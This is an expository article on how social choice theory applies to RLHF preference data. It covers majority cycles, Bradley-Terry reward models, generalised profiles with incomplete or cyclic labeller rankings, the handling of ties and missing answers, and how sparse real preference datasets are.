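# Preference profiles with incomplete and cyclic individual rankings in human feedback data

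## What is a preference profile, and how do human comparisons come to form one?

A preference profile is a record of what each member of a group prefers among a set of options. The term comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. A typical profile in that field is a collection of ballots, each of which ranks every candidate. Developers of AI systems now collect similar records when they pay people to compare a language model's outputs, then train the model on the answers. These answers also form a profile, but it is incomplete because each person judges only a small number of pairs, and a person's judgements may not fit together into a ranking.

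### From comparisons to a trained model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three steps.

A developer first collects comparisons by taking a prompt, obtaining two or more outputs, and asking a person which is best. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, uses the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish", which he gave to two commercial models in February 2025. One poem is in tidy rhyming couplets and ends with the ocean growing in the goldfish's heart. The other is looser and mentions the three-second memory, and its goldfish looks forward to fresh flakes or perhaps a castle. Preferences are useful here because there is no correct poem to check the outputs against. Call the poems *a*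 and *b*. They are the responses, the person judging them is a labeller, and the labeller's verdict that *a* is better is a comparison, written *a* ≻ *b*.

The second step is to fit a reward model, a function (in practice a neural network) that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers adjust it until the winners in the comparison data tend to score higher than the losers. It can then score poems that no labeller has read.

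In step three the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, because a model that pursues the score without restraint tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. (There are shortcuts. Conitzer and colleagues mention Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model.)

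In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to help train OpenAI's InstructGPT models and used some 33,000 prompts for the reward model. To save time, they showed a labeller between four and nine responses at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of *K* responses yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. The labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call that quite high for such a complex task, and it may be, but random choice would give 50 per cent. Two labellers still disagreed more than a quarter of the time, although the reward model gives each response a single score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly treats RLHF as an economics problem of eliciting preferences and aggregating them across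 people.

### Preference relations and the classical profile

A preference here is a comparative evaluation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses in the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". A person's preference relation consists of all their pairwise judgments about a set of options. In the notation used here, *x* ≽ *y* means "*x* is at least as good as *y*", *x* ≻ *y* means "*x* is better than *y*", and *x* ∼ *y* means "*x* and *y* are equally good".

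Voting theorists usually want such a relation to have two properties. Completeness means that for any two options *x* and *y*, either *x* ≽ *y* or *y* ≽ *x*, so the person either prefers one or holds them equal. Transitivity means that if *x* ≽ *y* and *y* ≽ *z*, then *x* ≽ *z*. A relation with both properties is a ranking, and a ranking without ties is a strict ranking, a list from best to worst. Completeness is assumed more for convenience than as a description of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most applications of preference logic take it for granted, but that in many everyday cases people neither have complete preferences nor need them.

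Transitivity rules out most of the possible ways to answer when there are many responses to compare. A third goldfish poem, *c*, brings the number of pairs to three, and a labeller who must name a winner for each pair can answer in 2³ = 8 ways. Six of these are rankings, and the other two are cycles: *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c*, *c* ≻ *a*, and its reverse. With nine responses there are 36 pairs and about 69 billion ways to answer, of which only 362,880 are rankings. These counts don't estimate how often labellers contradict themselves, because nobody answers at random. How the developer collects the comparisons also matters, since a labeller who sees the 36 pairs one at a time can easily produce a cycle, but one who sorts the nine responses into an order cannot.

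Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the classical definition of a profile. It starts with *n* voters and a set of at least three alternatives, and gives each voter *i* a preference order ≻ᵢ over the whole set. The profile is the list (≻₁, ≻₂, …, ≻ₙ). A social choice function takes a profile and returns one winner, while a social welfare function returns a ranking for the whole group. *Voting Methods* follows much of the voting literature in assuming that every ballot is a linear ranking of the candidates. A profile is complete if every voter ranks all the alternatives this way, with no gaps or cycles.

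Kenneth Arrow's theorem, the most famous in the field, assumes complete profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts that Condorcet studied majority voting in the eighteenth century, and that Arrow later studied a whole class of aggregation methods. Arrow considered rules that accept any collection of individual rankings and always return a complete and transitive group preference. He also required a rule to put *x* above *y* whenever everybody does, and to decide between *x* and *y* using only how individuals rank those two options. He proved that, with three or more options, the only such rules are dictatorships, in which the group always follows the strict preferences of one particular voter.

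### The majority relation and the Condorcet paradox

A natural way to combine rankings is to compare the responses in pairs. Response *x* defeats *y* if more than half of the group prefers *x* to *y*, and the majority relation is the full set of these results. A response that defeats every other response is the Condorcet winner. A group can have at most one, since two would have to defeat each other.

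It can also have none. Split a population into three equal groups with the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*.

| Share of population | Ranking | *a* or *b*? | *b* or *c*? | *c* or *a*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| One third | *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a* | *b* | *b* | *c* |
| One third | *c* ≻ *a* ≻ *b* | *a* | *c* | *c* |
| Majority | | *a*, by 2/3 | *b*, by 2/3 | *c*, by 2/3 |

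Two thirds prefer *a* to *b*, two thirds prefer *b* to *c*, and two thirds prefer *c* to *a*. This is the Condorcet paradox. Every individual in the table is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, called a majority cycle. This can happen because each majority consists of different people. The first and third groups prefer *a* to *b*, the first and second prefer *b* to *c*, the second and third prefer *c* to *a*, and nobody belongs to all three majorities. In an individual cycle, by contrast, a single labeller prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Much confusion about feedback data comes from treating the two kinds of cycle as the same.

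Majorities can form a cycle without the perfect symmetry of the previous example. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters: four rank the options *abc*, four *acb*, nine *bca*, four *cab* and two *cba*. Here *a* beats *b* by 12 votes to 11, *b* beats *c* by 13 to 10, and *c* beats *a* by 15 to 8. Three well-regarded voting methods each pick a different winner. Borda count, which awards points by position on each ballot, elects *c*. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and counts again, elects *a*. Ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, elects *b*.

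Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, simulated populations with every possible mix of the six rankings of three responses, and about 6 per cent of the mixes produced a majority cycle. A group can still have a clear best response even when majority votes can't rank the others. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51, 51 and 54 per cent, while a fourth beats all three with majorities of 53, 52 and 51 per cent.

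### The Bradley-Terry model

Developers who fit a reward model do not normally hold pairwise elections. They use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and sets the chance that a labeller prefers *y* to *y′* at

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

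The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 to about 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, winner) − *r*(*x*, loser)) over the data.

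The model assumes that each response has one true score, the same for every labeller, and that people disagree because their perception of it is noisy. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes labellers interchangeable and treats a conflict between two of them as measurement error around a shared standard, when it might be a real difference in values. If one labeller loves rhyming couplets and another can't stand them, the model can't represent that difference. Lambert traces the justification for a single score to the utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose axioms include completeness and transitivity, and thinks that essentially none of those axioms hold for RLHF data.

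Bradley-Terry also constrains how the pairs relate, because it makes odds multiply along a chain. If *a* beats *b* at odds of two to one, and *b* beats *c* at two to one, then *a* must beat *c* at four to one, or 80 per cent of the time. In the Condorcet paradox the first two conditions hold, but *a* beats *c* only a third of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this, because it would need *r*(*a*) > *r*(*b*) > *r*(*c*) > *r*(*a*), so the fitted scores can only approximate the observed proportions.

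### Theorems about rankings, data made of pairs

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the data used in social choice and RLHF. Social choice theorists work with a fixed set of voters and a fixed, finite list of candidates, and often assume that each voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible responses are endless. Each labeller sees only a small subset of the responses, and only a small subset of labellers sees each response, with no guarantee about who gives feedback on what. Even when labellers rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT, they rank only the four to nine they are shown. According to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), usually no more than one labeller answers any given comparison, since a second opinion would double the cost. For a typical prompt, then, the profile contains a partial ranking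 from one labeller and nothing from the other 39 or so.

This changes what "majority" means. Liu and colleagues define P(*y* ≻ *y′*) as the expected fraction of individuals who prefer *y* to *y′*. Xiao and colleagues use the same symbol for the pooled win rate, the share of recorded comparisons between the two that *y* won. The two numbers are equal if everyone ranks everything. But if only one labeller has seen the pair, the pooled win rate is 0 or 1 and the "majority" is just that labeller.

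Researchers nevertheless prove results for complete profiles and draw conclusions about RLHF. In the clearest case, Liu and colleagues assume that every labeller holds a strict ranking of all *n* responses to a prompt, and that the labellers draw their rankings independently from a probability model in which no response is overwhelmingly more popular than the rest. With at least three labellers, the probability of a majority cycle is then at least 1 − *c*₁e^(−*c*₂*n*) for positive constants *c*₁ and *c*₂, so it approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. They conclude that models trained by RLHF will fail to represent human preferences. They acknowledge that perfectly consistent labellers are an idealisation, but argue that real people's lapses only strengthen the case against reward scores. That's a fair answer about inconsistency, but it doesn't address missing comparisons. The theorem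 may well describe what labellers would have said if asked to compare every pair of responses, but the reward model is trained only on the comparisons they were asked to make.

Papers can also omit or misstate a result's conditions when they cite it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites this theorem as showing that cycles become near-certain "as the annotator pool grows", and infers that reward-based alignment is fragile under general preferences. But in the theorem, the number of responses grows rather than the number of labellers, and each labeller ranks every response. Halpern and colleagues are more careful about conditions. They stress early on that feedback covers only a sparse set of comparisons from a few evaluators. When they later show that a reward model can rank two responses against the unanimous view of the labellers, they state that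 the proof assumes every labeller's preference on every pair is known.

The choice of profile can reverse a conclusion. On complete profiles, fitting Bradley-Terry scores can fail to rank the Condorcet winner first. Xiao and colleagues instead assume that exactly one labeller compares each pair and allow individual cycles. They prove that the same fitting procedure then always ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one. Their result uses what they call a generalised preference profile, in which a labeller's comparisons may be incomplete and may contain cycles.

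## How is a profile defined when a labeller's comparisons may be incomplete or cyclic?

Xiao and colleagues start with a finite set of responses to one prompt, $\mathcal{Y} = \{y_1, \ldots, y_n\}$, and a set of labellers, $\mathcal{U} = \{1, \ldots, m\}$. Given two different responses *y* and *y′*, a labeller may express *y* ≻ *y′* or *y′* ≻ *y*. The comparisons that labeller *i* expresses form a set, τᵢ, and the profile is the tuple of these sets:

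$$\boldsymbol{\tau} = (\tau_1, \tau_2, \ldots, \tau_m).$$

In a complete profile, every τᵢ is a full ranking, whereas in a generalised profile, τᵢ may lack some pairs, and the pairs it contains need not be transitive. A labeller who has seen only two of the nine responses to a prompt contributes a set with a single comparison, and one who has seen none contributes the empty set.

The pooled win rate comes straight from these sets. Let *N*(*y*, *y′*) be the number of labellers whose set contains *y* ≻ *y′*. Then

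$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{N(y,y')}{N(y,y') + N(y',y)},$$

and *y* defeats *y′* if this is more than one half. The denominator is the number of labellers who compared the pair, which in a complete profile is always *m*. In a generalised profile it can differ from pair to pair.

A labeller's comparisons can be non-transitive in two ways. They can form a cycle, as when the labeller states *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c* and *c* ≻ *a*. They can also be incomplete, as when the labeller states *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *c* but never sees *a* and *c* together. The incomplete set is non-transitive because it lacks *a* ≻ *c*, which transitivity requires, but the comparisons in it do not contradict each other.

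The tuple also records which labeller made each comparison. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a dataset with just three comparisons, *y*₁ ≻ *y*₂, *y*₂ ≻ *y*₃ and *y*₃ ≻ *y*₁, which may come from one labeller or from several. A profile in which one labeller made all three comparisons contains an individual cycle, while a profile in which three labellers made one each does not. The pooled win rates are the same for both profiles, at 1 for each of the three comparisons.

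Xiao and colleagues justify individual cycles by saying that they know of no requirement that a labeller give a strict ranking. This is in tension with the passage they quote from the InstructGPT paper, whose labellers ranked responses and so couldn't have produced a cycle.

### Heitzig's version, and why he dropped the usual assumptions

*Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* (Heitzig, 2002) defines a very similar object for voting theory. For every ordered pair of options (*x*, *y*), each individual says whether *x* is at least as desirable to them as *y*. The pairs for which individual *i* says yes form a relation *R*ᵢ, and the profile is the tuple of these relations. Heitzig requires only that each relation be reflexive, meaning that every option is at least as desirable as itself, and he does so purely by convention.

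The two questions about each pair have four possible combinations of answers. Someone who says yes to "*x* at least as good as *y*" and no to the reverse strictly prefers *x*, and the opposite answers give a strict preference for *y*. Two yeses mean that the person finds the options equally good, which Heitzig calls equivalence, and two noes mean that the person is undecided. Voting theorists usually speak of "indifference", but Heitzig objects that this word does not distinguish equivalence from undecidedness. Xiao and colleagues allow only three possibilities for a pair, in which one response wins, the other wins, or there is no comparison. Heitzig's voters have all considered every pair, so a missing preference is always somebody's answer, whereas in feedback data it usually means that the labeller was not asked about the pair.

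His main argument against completeness is that people judge by more than one criterion. Suppose a labeller cares about rhyme and wit, and considers one goldfish poem at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on both counts. The poem in tidy couplets has better rhymes, and the poem about the castle is wittier. The labeller then considers neither poem at least as good as the other, although each criterion on its own gives an orderly ranking.

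Heitzig relies on a standard result in order theory that any partial order on a finite set (a transitive relation without ties that may leave pairs uncompared) is the intersection of at most as many rankings as the set has elements. The intersection places *x* above *y* when all the rankings do. So if voters may use several criteria and combine them this way, the voting rule must handle every possible partial order. Ties can also appear if some criteria are pass-or-fail tests. Heitzig calls this consequence indisputable, and it is for voters who require their criteria to agree. But people can also weigh wit against rhyme and choose one side, and a labelling form that demands a winner forces them to. The argument shows that an incomplete preference can be reasonable, but not how many labellers have one.

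Heitzig adds that undecided voters and voters who rate two options as equal may want different things. A voter who rates them as equal may want the group to accept both or neither. An undecided voter may want to leave the choice to people who know or care more about it, which he thinks is common when there are many options or the voter has limited information.

Cycles get much less space. Heitzig remarks that other researchers have noticed them in individual preferences, and that they cause little trouble for a voting rule that uses only counts, such as how many people prefer *x* to *y* and how many are undecided. That is right as a point about computation, since the counting works the same way whether or not a voter is consistent. It gives no reason to think that an answer from a cycle deserves as much weight as any other. He does identify one cost. If every voter has the same cycle, *a*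 ≻ *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a*, then each option is unanimously worse than another, and a rule that discards such options would discard all three. (The rules he builds to cope with this belong with the other methods of aggregation.)

### Types of individual relation

A generalised profile widens the set of permitted relations, whereas voting theorists have mostly narrowed it. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, start from complete profiles and survey the many ways of restricting them further. For example, majority cycles can't occur if the options lie along a single axis and every voter prefers options closer to their favourite. The table gives the main types of relation and the number of each possible for four responses.

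| Type of relation | Gaps? | Cycles? | Number for four responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear order (strict ranking) | no | no | 24 |
| Weak order (ranking with ties) | no | no | 75 |
| Strict partial order | yes | no | 219 |
| Acyclic relation | yes | no | 543 |
| Tournament | no | yes | 64 |
| Asymmetric relation | yes | yes | 729 |

Four responses make six pairs. A linear order puts the four in sequence, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 linear orders. A tournament has exactly one winner for every pair, so there are 2⁶ = 64 tournaments. An asymmetric relation has at most one winner for each pair. Each pair can go either way or stay empty, so there are 3⁶ = 729 asymmetric relations. The number of partial orders, 219, appears in *Number of partially ordered sets ("posets") with n labeled elements* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

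With four responses, a labeller's set in a generalised profile can be any of the 729 asymmetric relations. Three labellers can therefore form about 387 million generalised profiles, compared with 13,824 complete ones. Most of the additional relations have missing comparisons but no cycles, since 543 of the 729 are acyclic. With nine responses, there are 362,880 rankings and about 150 quadrillion asymmetric relations.

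The mathematics of strict partial orders is well developed, but these orders must be transitive, and raw comparisons often aren't, even when the labeller is consistent. The labeller who said *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *c* and never saw *a* with *c* has an acyclic relation that is not a partial order. Making it one requires adding *a* ≻ *c*, which may be a good guess but is not a recorded answer. The same problem arises with preorders, which permit ties but must also be transitive. Work on incomplete preferences often uses them, including *Graph Aggregation* (2016), which recommends attention to such preferences when the set of options is very large and notes that Arrow's theorem does not apply to them as it stands.

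A profile that is meant to include both ties and missing comparisons has to record ties separately, because strict comparisons alone don't distinguish the two. For example, a labeller who considers *a* and *b* equal and prefers both to *c* has the strict comparisons *a* ≻ *c* and *b* ≻ *c*. A labeller who never saw *a* with *b* can have the same strict comparisons.

### Three labellers and four responses

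Suppose three labellers compare responses from the set {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}. Labeller 1 ranks all four in that order, so their comparisons form a linear order. Labeller 2 reports only *b* ≻ *a* and *d* ≻ *c*, which is a strict partial order. Labeller 3 never sees *d* and reports *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c* and *c* ≻ *a*, an asymmetric relation that is both cyclic and incomplete. The three relations contain 11 comparisons in total.

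| Pair | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 | Pooled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | P(*a* ≻ *b*) = 2/3 |
| *a*, *c* | *a* | – | *c* | P(*a* ≻ *c*) = 1/2 |
| *b*, *c* | *b* | – | *b* | P(*b* ≻ *c*) = 2/2 = 1 |
| *c*, *d* | *c* | *d* | – | P(*c* ≻ *d*) = 1/2 |
| *a*, *d* | *a* | – | – | P(*a* ≻ *d*) = 1/1 = 1 |
| *b*, *d* | *b* | – | – | P(*b* ≻ *d*) = 1/1 = 1 |

A developer who keeps only the rates and discards the denominators can't tell that *b* ≻ *c* is better supported than *a* ≻ *d*. Both rates are 1, but one more labeller who disagreed would lower P(*b* ≻ *c*) to 2/3 and P(*a* ≻ *d*) to 1/2. The developer also couldn't combine these rates with a second batch of data, because that requires knowing how many answers each rate is based on.

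Counts that keep the denominators but drop the labellers' names also don't show whether any labeller's answers form a cycle. If the answer *c* ≻ *a* had come from labeller 2 instead of labeller 3, labeller 3 would be left with *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *c*. Labeller 2 would have *b* ≻ *a*, *d* ≻ *c* and *c* ≻ *a*, which fits the ranking *b*, *d*, *c*, *a*. Nobody would have a cycle, but every count in the table would be the same. The counts also don't show that labeller 1 supplied 6 of the 11 comparisons and was the only person to compare *a* or *b* with *d*.

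When so few labellers compare each pair, one missing answer can change the pooled result even if nobody's preferences change. Here *a* beats *b* and *d* and ties with *c*, so there is no Condorcet winner. If labeller 3 had never compared *a* with *c*, *a* would have won all its comparisons by pooled majority. If labeller 1 had skipped that pair instead, the pooled majorities would have formed a cycle, with *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*.

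In this example every pair has been compared by somebody, but *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization* opens with a profile where some pairs have not. One voter prefers *X*₂ and *X*₃ to *X*₄ and knows nothing about *X*₁. The other prefers *X*₁ to *X*₃ and knows nothing about the other two. Three of the six pairs have no comparisons, so their pooled win rate is 0/0. The paper still proposes a ranking, with *X*₁ slightly ahead of *X*₂ because it defeated a stronger opponent, followed by *X*₃ and *X*₄. This is sensible enough, but no voter compared *X*₁ with *X*₂ or *X*₂ with *X*₃, so those parts of the ranking come from the method's assumptions about how strength carries over from one opponent to the next.

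Heitzig sets 0/0 to 1 in both directions, so the two rates for an empty pair add up, strangely, to 2. This distinguishes an empty pair from an evenly divided one, where both rates are 1/2. A developer who fills empty pairs with 1/2 can't tell the two apart from the rates.

### What counts as a majority when some people haven't answered?

Definitions also differ in which labellers they count. Xiao and colleagues divide by the number of labellers who compared the pair, whereas *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) requires a majority of all labellers. In the example, *b* defeats *d* by the pooled win rate, based on labeller 1's answer alone. One labeller out of three is not a majority, so only *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* meet the stricter standard.

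Definitions of unanimity differ in the same way. Xiao and colleagues call a preference unanimous if all existing comparisons of the pair agree, which is true of *b* over *c*, *a* over *d* and *b* over *d*. Hollender and Kraiczy require the comparison to appear in every voter's set. No comparison here does, because labeller 2 answered only two questions and disagreed with labeller 1 on both. On sparse data, "the reward model respects unanimous preferences" can therefore mean very different things, and under the second definition it may hold simply because there are no unanimous preferences.

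The two papers also define a profile differently. Xiao and colleagues treat the recorded comparisons as the profile itself. Hollender and Kraiczy assume that each voter has a hidden weak order over all possible responses, and that the data are a non-empty, finite set of strict comparisons that all agree with this order. Such a set can have gaps but never a cycle, so their model excludes Labeller 3. This assumption is much easier to defend for their voters, which are few and are mainly written principles such as "prefer the less toxic response", than it would be for 40 contractors.

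*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) goes further and assumes that each evaluator has a strict ranking of all the alternatives. It defines a profile as a probability distribution over rankings, where each ranking's probability is the share of the population that holds it. The paper concedes that collecting full rankings is often too expensive, so it works from pairwise win rates instead. It defines its learning algorithms only on win rates that some distribution over rankings could generate.

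The three-labeller example falls outside that definition. A person who ranks *a*, *b* and *c* can agree with at most two of the statements *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c* and *c* ≻ *a*. Averaged over any population of rankings, then, the three win rates add up to at most 2. (The Condorcet paradox reaches this limit exactly, with 2/3 three times. Heitzig proves the same bound for rankings with ties, if the win rates leave the ties out.) In the example the sum is

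$$P(a \succ b) + P(b \succ c) + P(c \succ a) = \tfrac{2}{3} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{13}{6} > 2.$$

No population of complete rankings has these win rates. The sum stays at 13/6 even if *c* ≻ *a* moves from labeller 3 to labeller 2, which removes the cycle and leaves every labeller consistent. Missing comparisons alone are enough to push the sum past the limit, because each of the three rates then averages over a different group of people.

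### Repeated answers, ties and several prompts

A set can contain *a* ≻ *b* only once, but developers sometimes show a labeller the same pair again, and the answer may change. To record repeated answers, we can replace the set τᵢ with counts *c*ᵢ(*y*, *y′*), the number of times labeller *i* preferred *y* to *y′*. Xiao and colleagues' definition is the special case in which a labeller compares each pair at most once.

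There are two ways to pool counts across labellers. Suppose labeller 2 sees *a* and *b* four times and prefers *b* three times, while labellers 1 and 3 still prefer *a*, once each. Adding up all the answers, which weights each answer equally, gives *a* three wins out of six, a rate of 1/2. Averaging the labellers' individual rates, which weights each labeller equally, gives (1 + 1 + 1/4)/3 = 3/4. So *a* ties with *b* under the first method but defeats *b* under the second. Ordinary reward modelling uses the first. Its training data, in the notation of Halpern and colleagues, are triples of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, with no entry for the labeller, so someone who answers more often has more influence on the fit.

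Storing contradictory answers without counts can be misleading. If labeller 2's record contains both *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *a*, it is no longer asymmetric. If the developer reads each answer as "at least as good", as in Heitzig's relations, they will mistake the contradiction for a report that *a* and *b* are equally good.

Ties that labellers actually report need separate treatment, and researchers disagree about how to score them. In the original example, suppose that labeller 2 also compares *b* with *c* and calls them equal, while the other two prefer *b*. Xiao and colleagues let the developer resolve ties arbitrarily, which makes P(*b* ≻ *c*) either 1 or 2/3. Halpern and colleagues suggest counting a tie as half a win for each side, which gives 5/6. Heitzig considers several ratios, including one that leaves ties out and gives 1, and another that adds the tie to both sides' totals and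 gives 3/4. *b* defeats *c* under all of these methods, so the choice makes little difference to counting majorities here. It matters more when ties are common or the strict preferences are nearly evenly split.

The definition also covers only one prompt. Developers collect comparisons on thousands of prompts, and a labeller can, without contradiction, prefer rhyme in a poem about a goldfish and free verse in a poem about a cat. The full record therefore needs a separate relation, or table of counts, for each pair of labeller and prompt *x*. Halpern and colleagues write the win rate as $P_x(y \succ y')$, with the prompt as a subscript.

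Since labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, no chain of comparisons ever leads from a goldfish poem to an answer about income tax. This leaves part of a Bradley-Terry reward model undetermined. Add any constant *k*(*x*) to the scores of all the responses to prompt *x*, and the differences within the prompt stay the same:

$$\big(r(x,y) + k(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y') + k(x)\big) = r(x,y) - r(x,y').$$

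The predicted probabilities don't change either. A neural network will still give either the poem or the tax answer a higher score, but no labeller's comparison is direct evidence of which should score higher.

### From a fixed ballot to unlimited text

Dai and Fleisig treat a prompt together with its response as a single option and assume that all such options are comparable, because the goal is a reward function that can score any response to any prompt. Their table comparing elections with preference modelling includes this difference and several others that would remain even if voters could cast partial ballots. Xiao and colleagues let each labeller answer only some of the questions, but they still fix the lists of responses and labellers.

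Heitzig assumes a finite set of options and says this is no real restriction, because only finitely many are ever feasible in practice. That holds for a committee choosing between candidates, but a language model can write a new response each time it runs. The set $\mathcal{Y}$ in the definition is therefore a sample, and a second run would produce a different profile even with the same labellers. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) likewise starts from a set of candidates too large to list, and argues that AI alignment has made the problem of incomplete ballots extreme.

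The labellers are a sample too. An electoral rule has to satisfy the people who voted, but a developer wants to know what a wider population would prefer. Dai and Fleisig therefore model the labellers as draws from that population, so the pooled win rate can only estimate its preferences. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* assumes that researchers can keep drawing new people and choose what to ask them, but that each person answers only a few questions. If each person makes only one or two comparisons, the data can't contain an individual cycle, because a cycle takes at least three.

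Elections and reward models also differ in their output. An election returns a winner or a short list, whereas a reward model must score responses that nobody has judged. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three kinds of extrapolation: to new responses, to new prompts and to people who weren't among the labellers. The set τᵢ supports none of these because it records responses only as labels. Knowing that someone prefers *a* to *b* therefore doesn't help predict how they would judge a new response *e*, even if *e* differs from *a* only in the position of one comma.

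Dai and Fleisig supply the missing structure by representing each prompt-response pair as a point *a* in a space of text features. Labeller *i* has a list of weights θᵢ for those features and values the text at the weighted sum ⟨θᵢ, *a*⟩. A preference between two texts therefore carries information about others with similar features. But because this model gives each labeller a value for every text, the labeller's underlying preferences can't be cyclic or incomplete. In the example, labeller 3's cycle could only be a mistake, and every missing comparison would be a preference that the labeller has but the data doesn't record. Dai and Fleisig's notation for the data, a set of pairwise comparisons per person, still allows the same incomplete and cyclic records as Xiao and colleagues' definition.

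The standards for judging the result also change. Theorists assess a voting rule by proving that it has certain properties, or by bounding how much worse its winner can be than the best option. Developers assess a reward model by its accuracy on new prompts and responses. Some of the classical properties have no obvious counterpart. One requires an option to win if more than half of the voters rank it first. Dai and Fleisig set it aside because a reward model doesn't choose a single winner. A more basic difficulty, which Xiao and colleagues point out, is that a labeller with cyclic preferences may have no first choice. Labeller 3, for example, prefers some other response to each of *a*, *b* and *c*, and has never seen *d*.

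## What does a missing, tied or refused comparison mean, and how should it be modelled?

The dashes in the three-labeller table mean only that no answer is on record, which can happen in at least four ways. The labeller may never have seen the two responses together (an unasked pair). They may have seen both and reported a tie. They may have been unable either to pick one or to call them equal (incomparability), as with Heitzig's voter who wants a poem to win on both rhyme and wit. Or they may have refused to answer, typically because both responses were bad.

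A small improvement to one option helps to tell a tie from incomparability. Suppose somebody fixes a clumsy line in poem *a*. A labeller who thought *a* and *b* were exactly equal should now prefer *a*, but one who couldn't weigh *a*'s rhymes against *b*'s wit may still be unable to choose.

Labelling forms seldom record why an annotator gave no preference. *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) describes a voting website, Allourideas, where voters who click "I can't decide" see a list of reasons: they like both ideas, like neither, think they are the same, or don't know enough. Only "the same" is clearly a tie. The annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". These options separate ties from refusals, but the last one covers both a pair of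 wrong answers and an item that nobody could judge reliably.

Unlike the other answers, "both bad" compares the responses with a standard rather than with each other. A Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so it cannot represent this information. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offered labellers the option "Neither response is valid", then removed every pair for which even one labeller chose it, along with the other labellers' answers. A developer could instead add an imaginary "just acceptable" response and record that it beat both real ones.

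### How much of the profile is missing?

Most of the gaps in real data are unasked pairs. The table gives figures for four datasets that researchers have published since 2024.

| Dataset | Size | Labellers per pair | Answers per labeller | Responses shown at once | Tie option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 821 answers | 1 | 9 (mean) | 2 | yes |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | 3 to 5 | roughly 20 to 30 (mean) | 2 | no |
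| Community Alignment | 233,319 choices | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts | 67 (median) | 4 | no, pick one |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | 4 | 184 (mean) | 2 | yes |

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, so no two of them judged the same pair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset built with 3,603 labellers in five countries. Several people answer the same prompt in this dataset, as they already did in MultiPref, although the paper calls Community Alignment the first preference dataset with this feature. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref has 227 labellers and 5,323 prompts, with about two pairs per prompt.

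Even MultiPref is nearly empty as a preference profile, because each pair has answers from only 4 of the 227 labellers, less than 2 per cent. In HelpSteer3-Preference, which had more than 6,400 labellers, the figure is below 0.1 per cent. Two older datasets that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, Anthropic's HH and PRISM, have one labeller per prompt. *ResponseRank* kept only one of MultiPref's four answers for each training pair, to make the data resemble ordinary RLHF data.

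A larger dataset doesn't necessarily have fewer gaps. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million comparisons from older datasets, but these cover 300,000 questions, or about four comparisons each. One of its sources, SHP-2, infers preferences from forum scores, counting a comment as preferred to another if it appeared later and still has the higher score. Such a comparison may not correspond to any individual's judgement, so it can't be assigned to a particular labeller's set.

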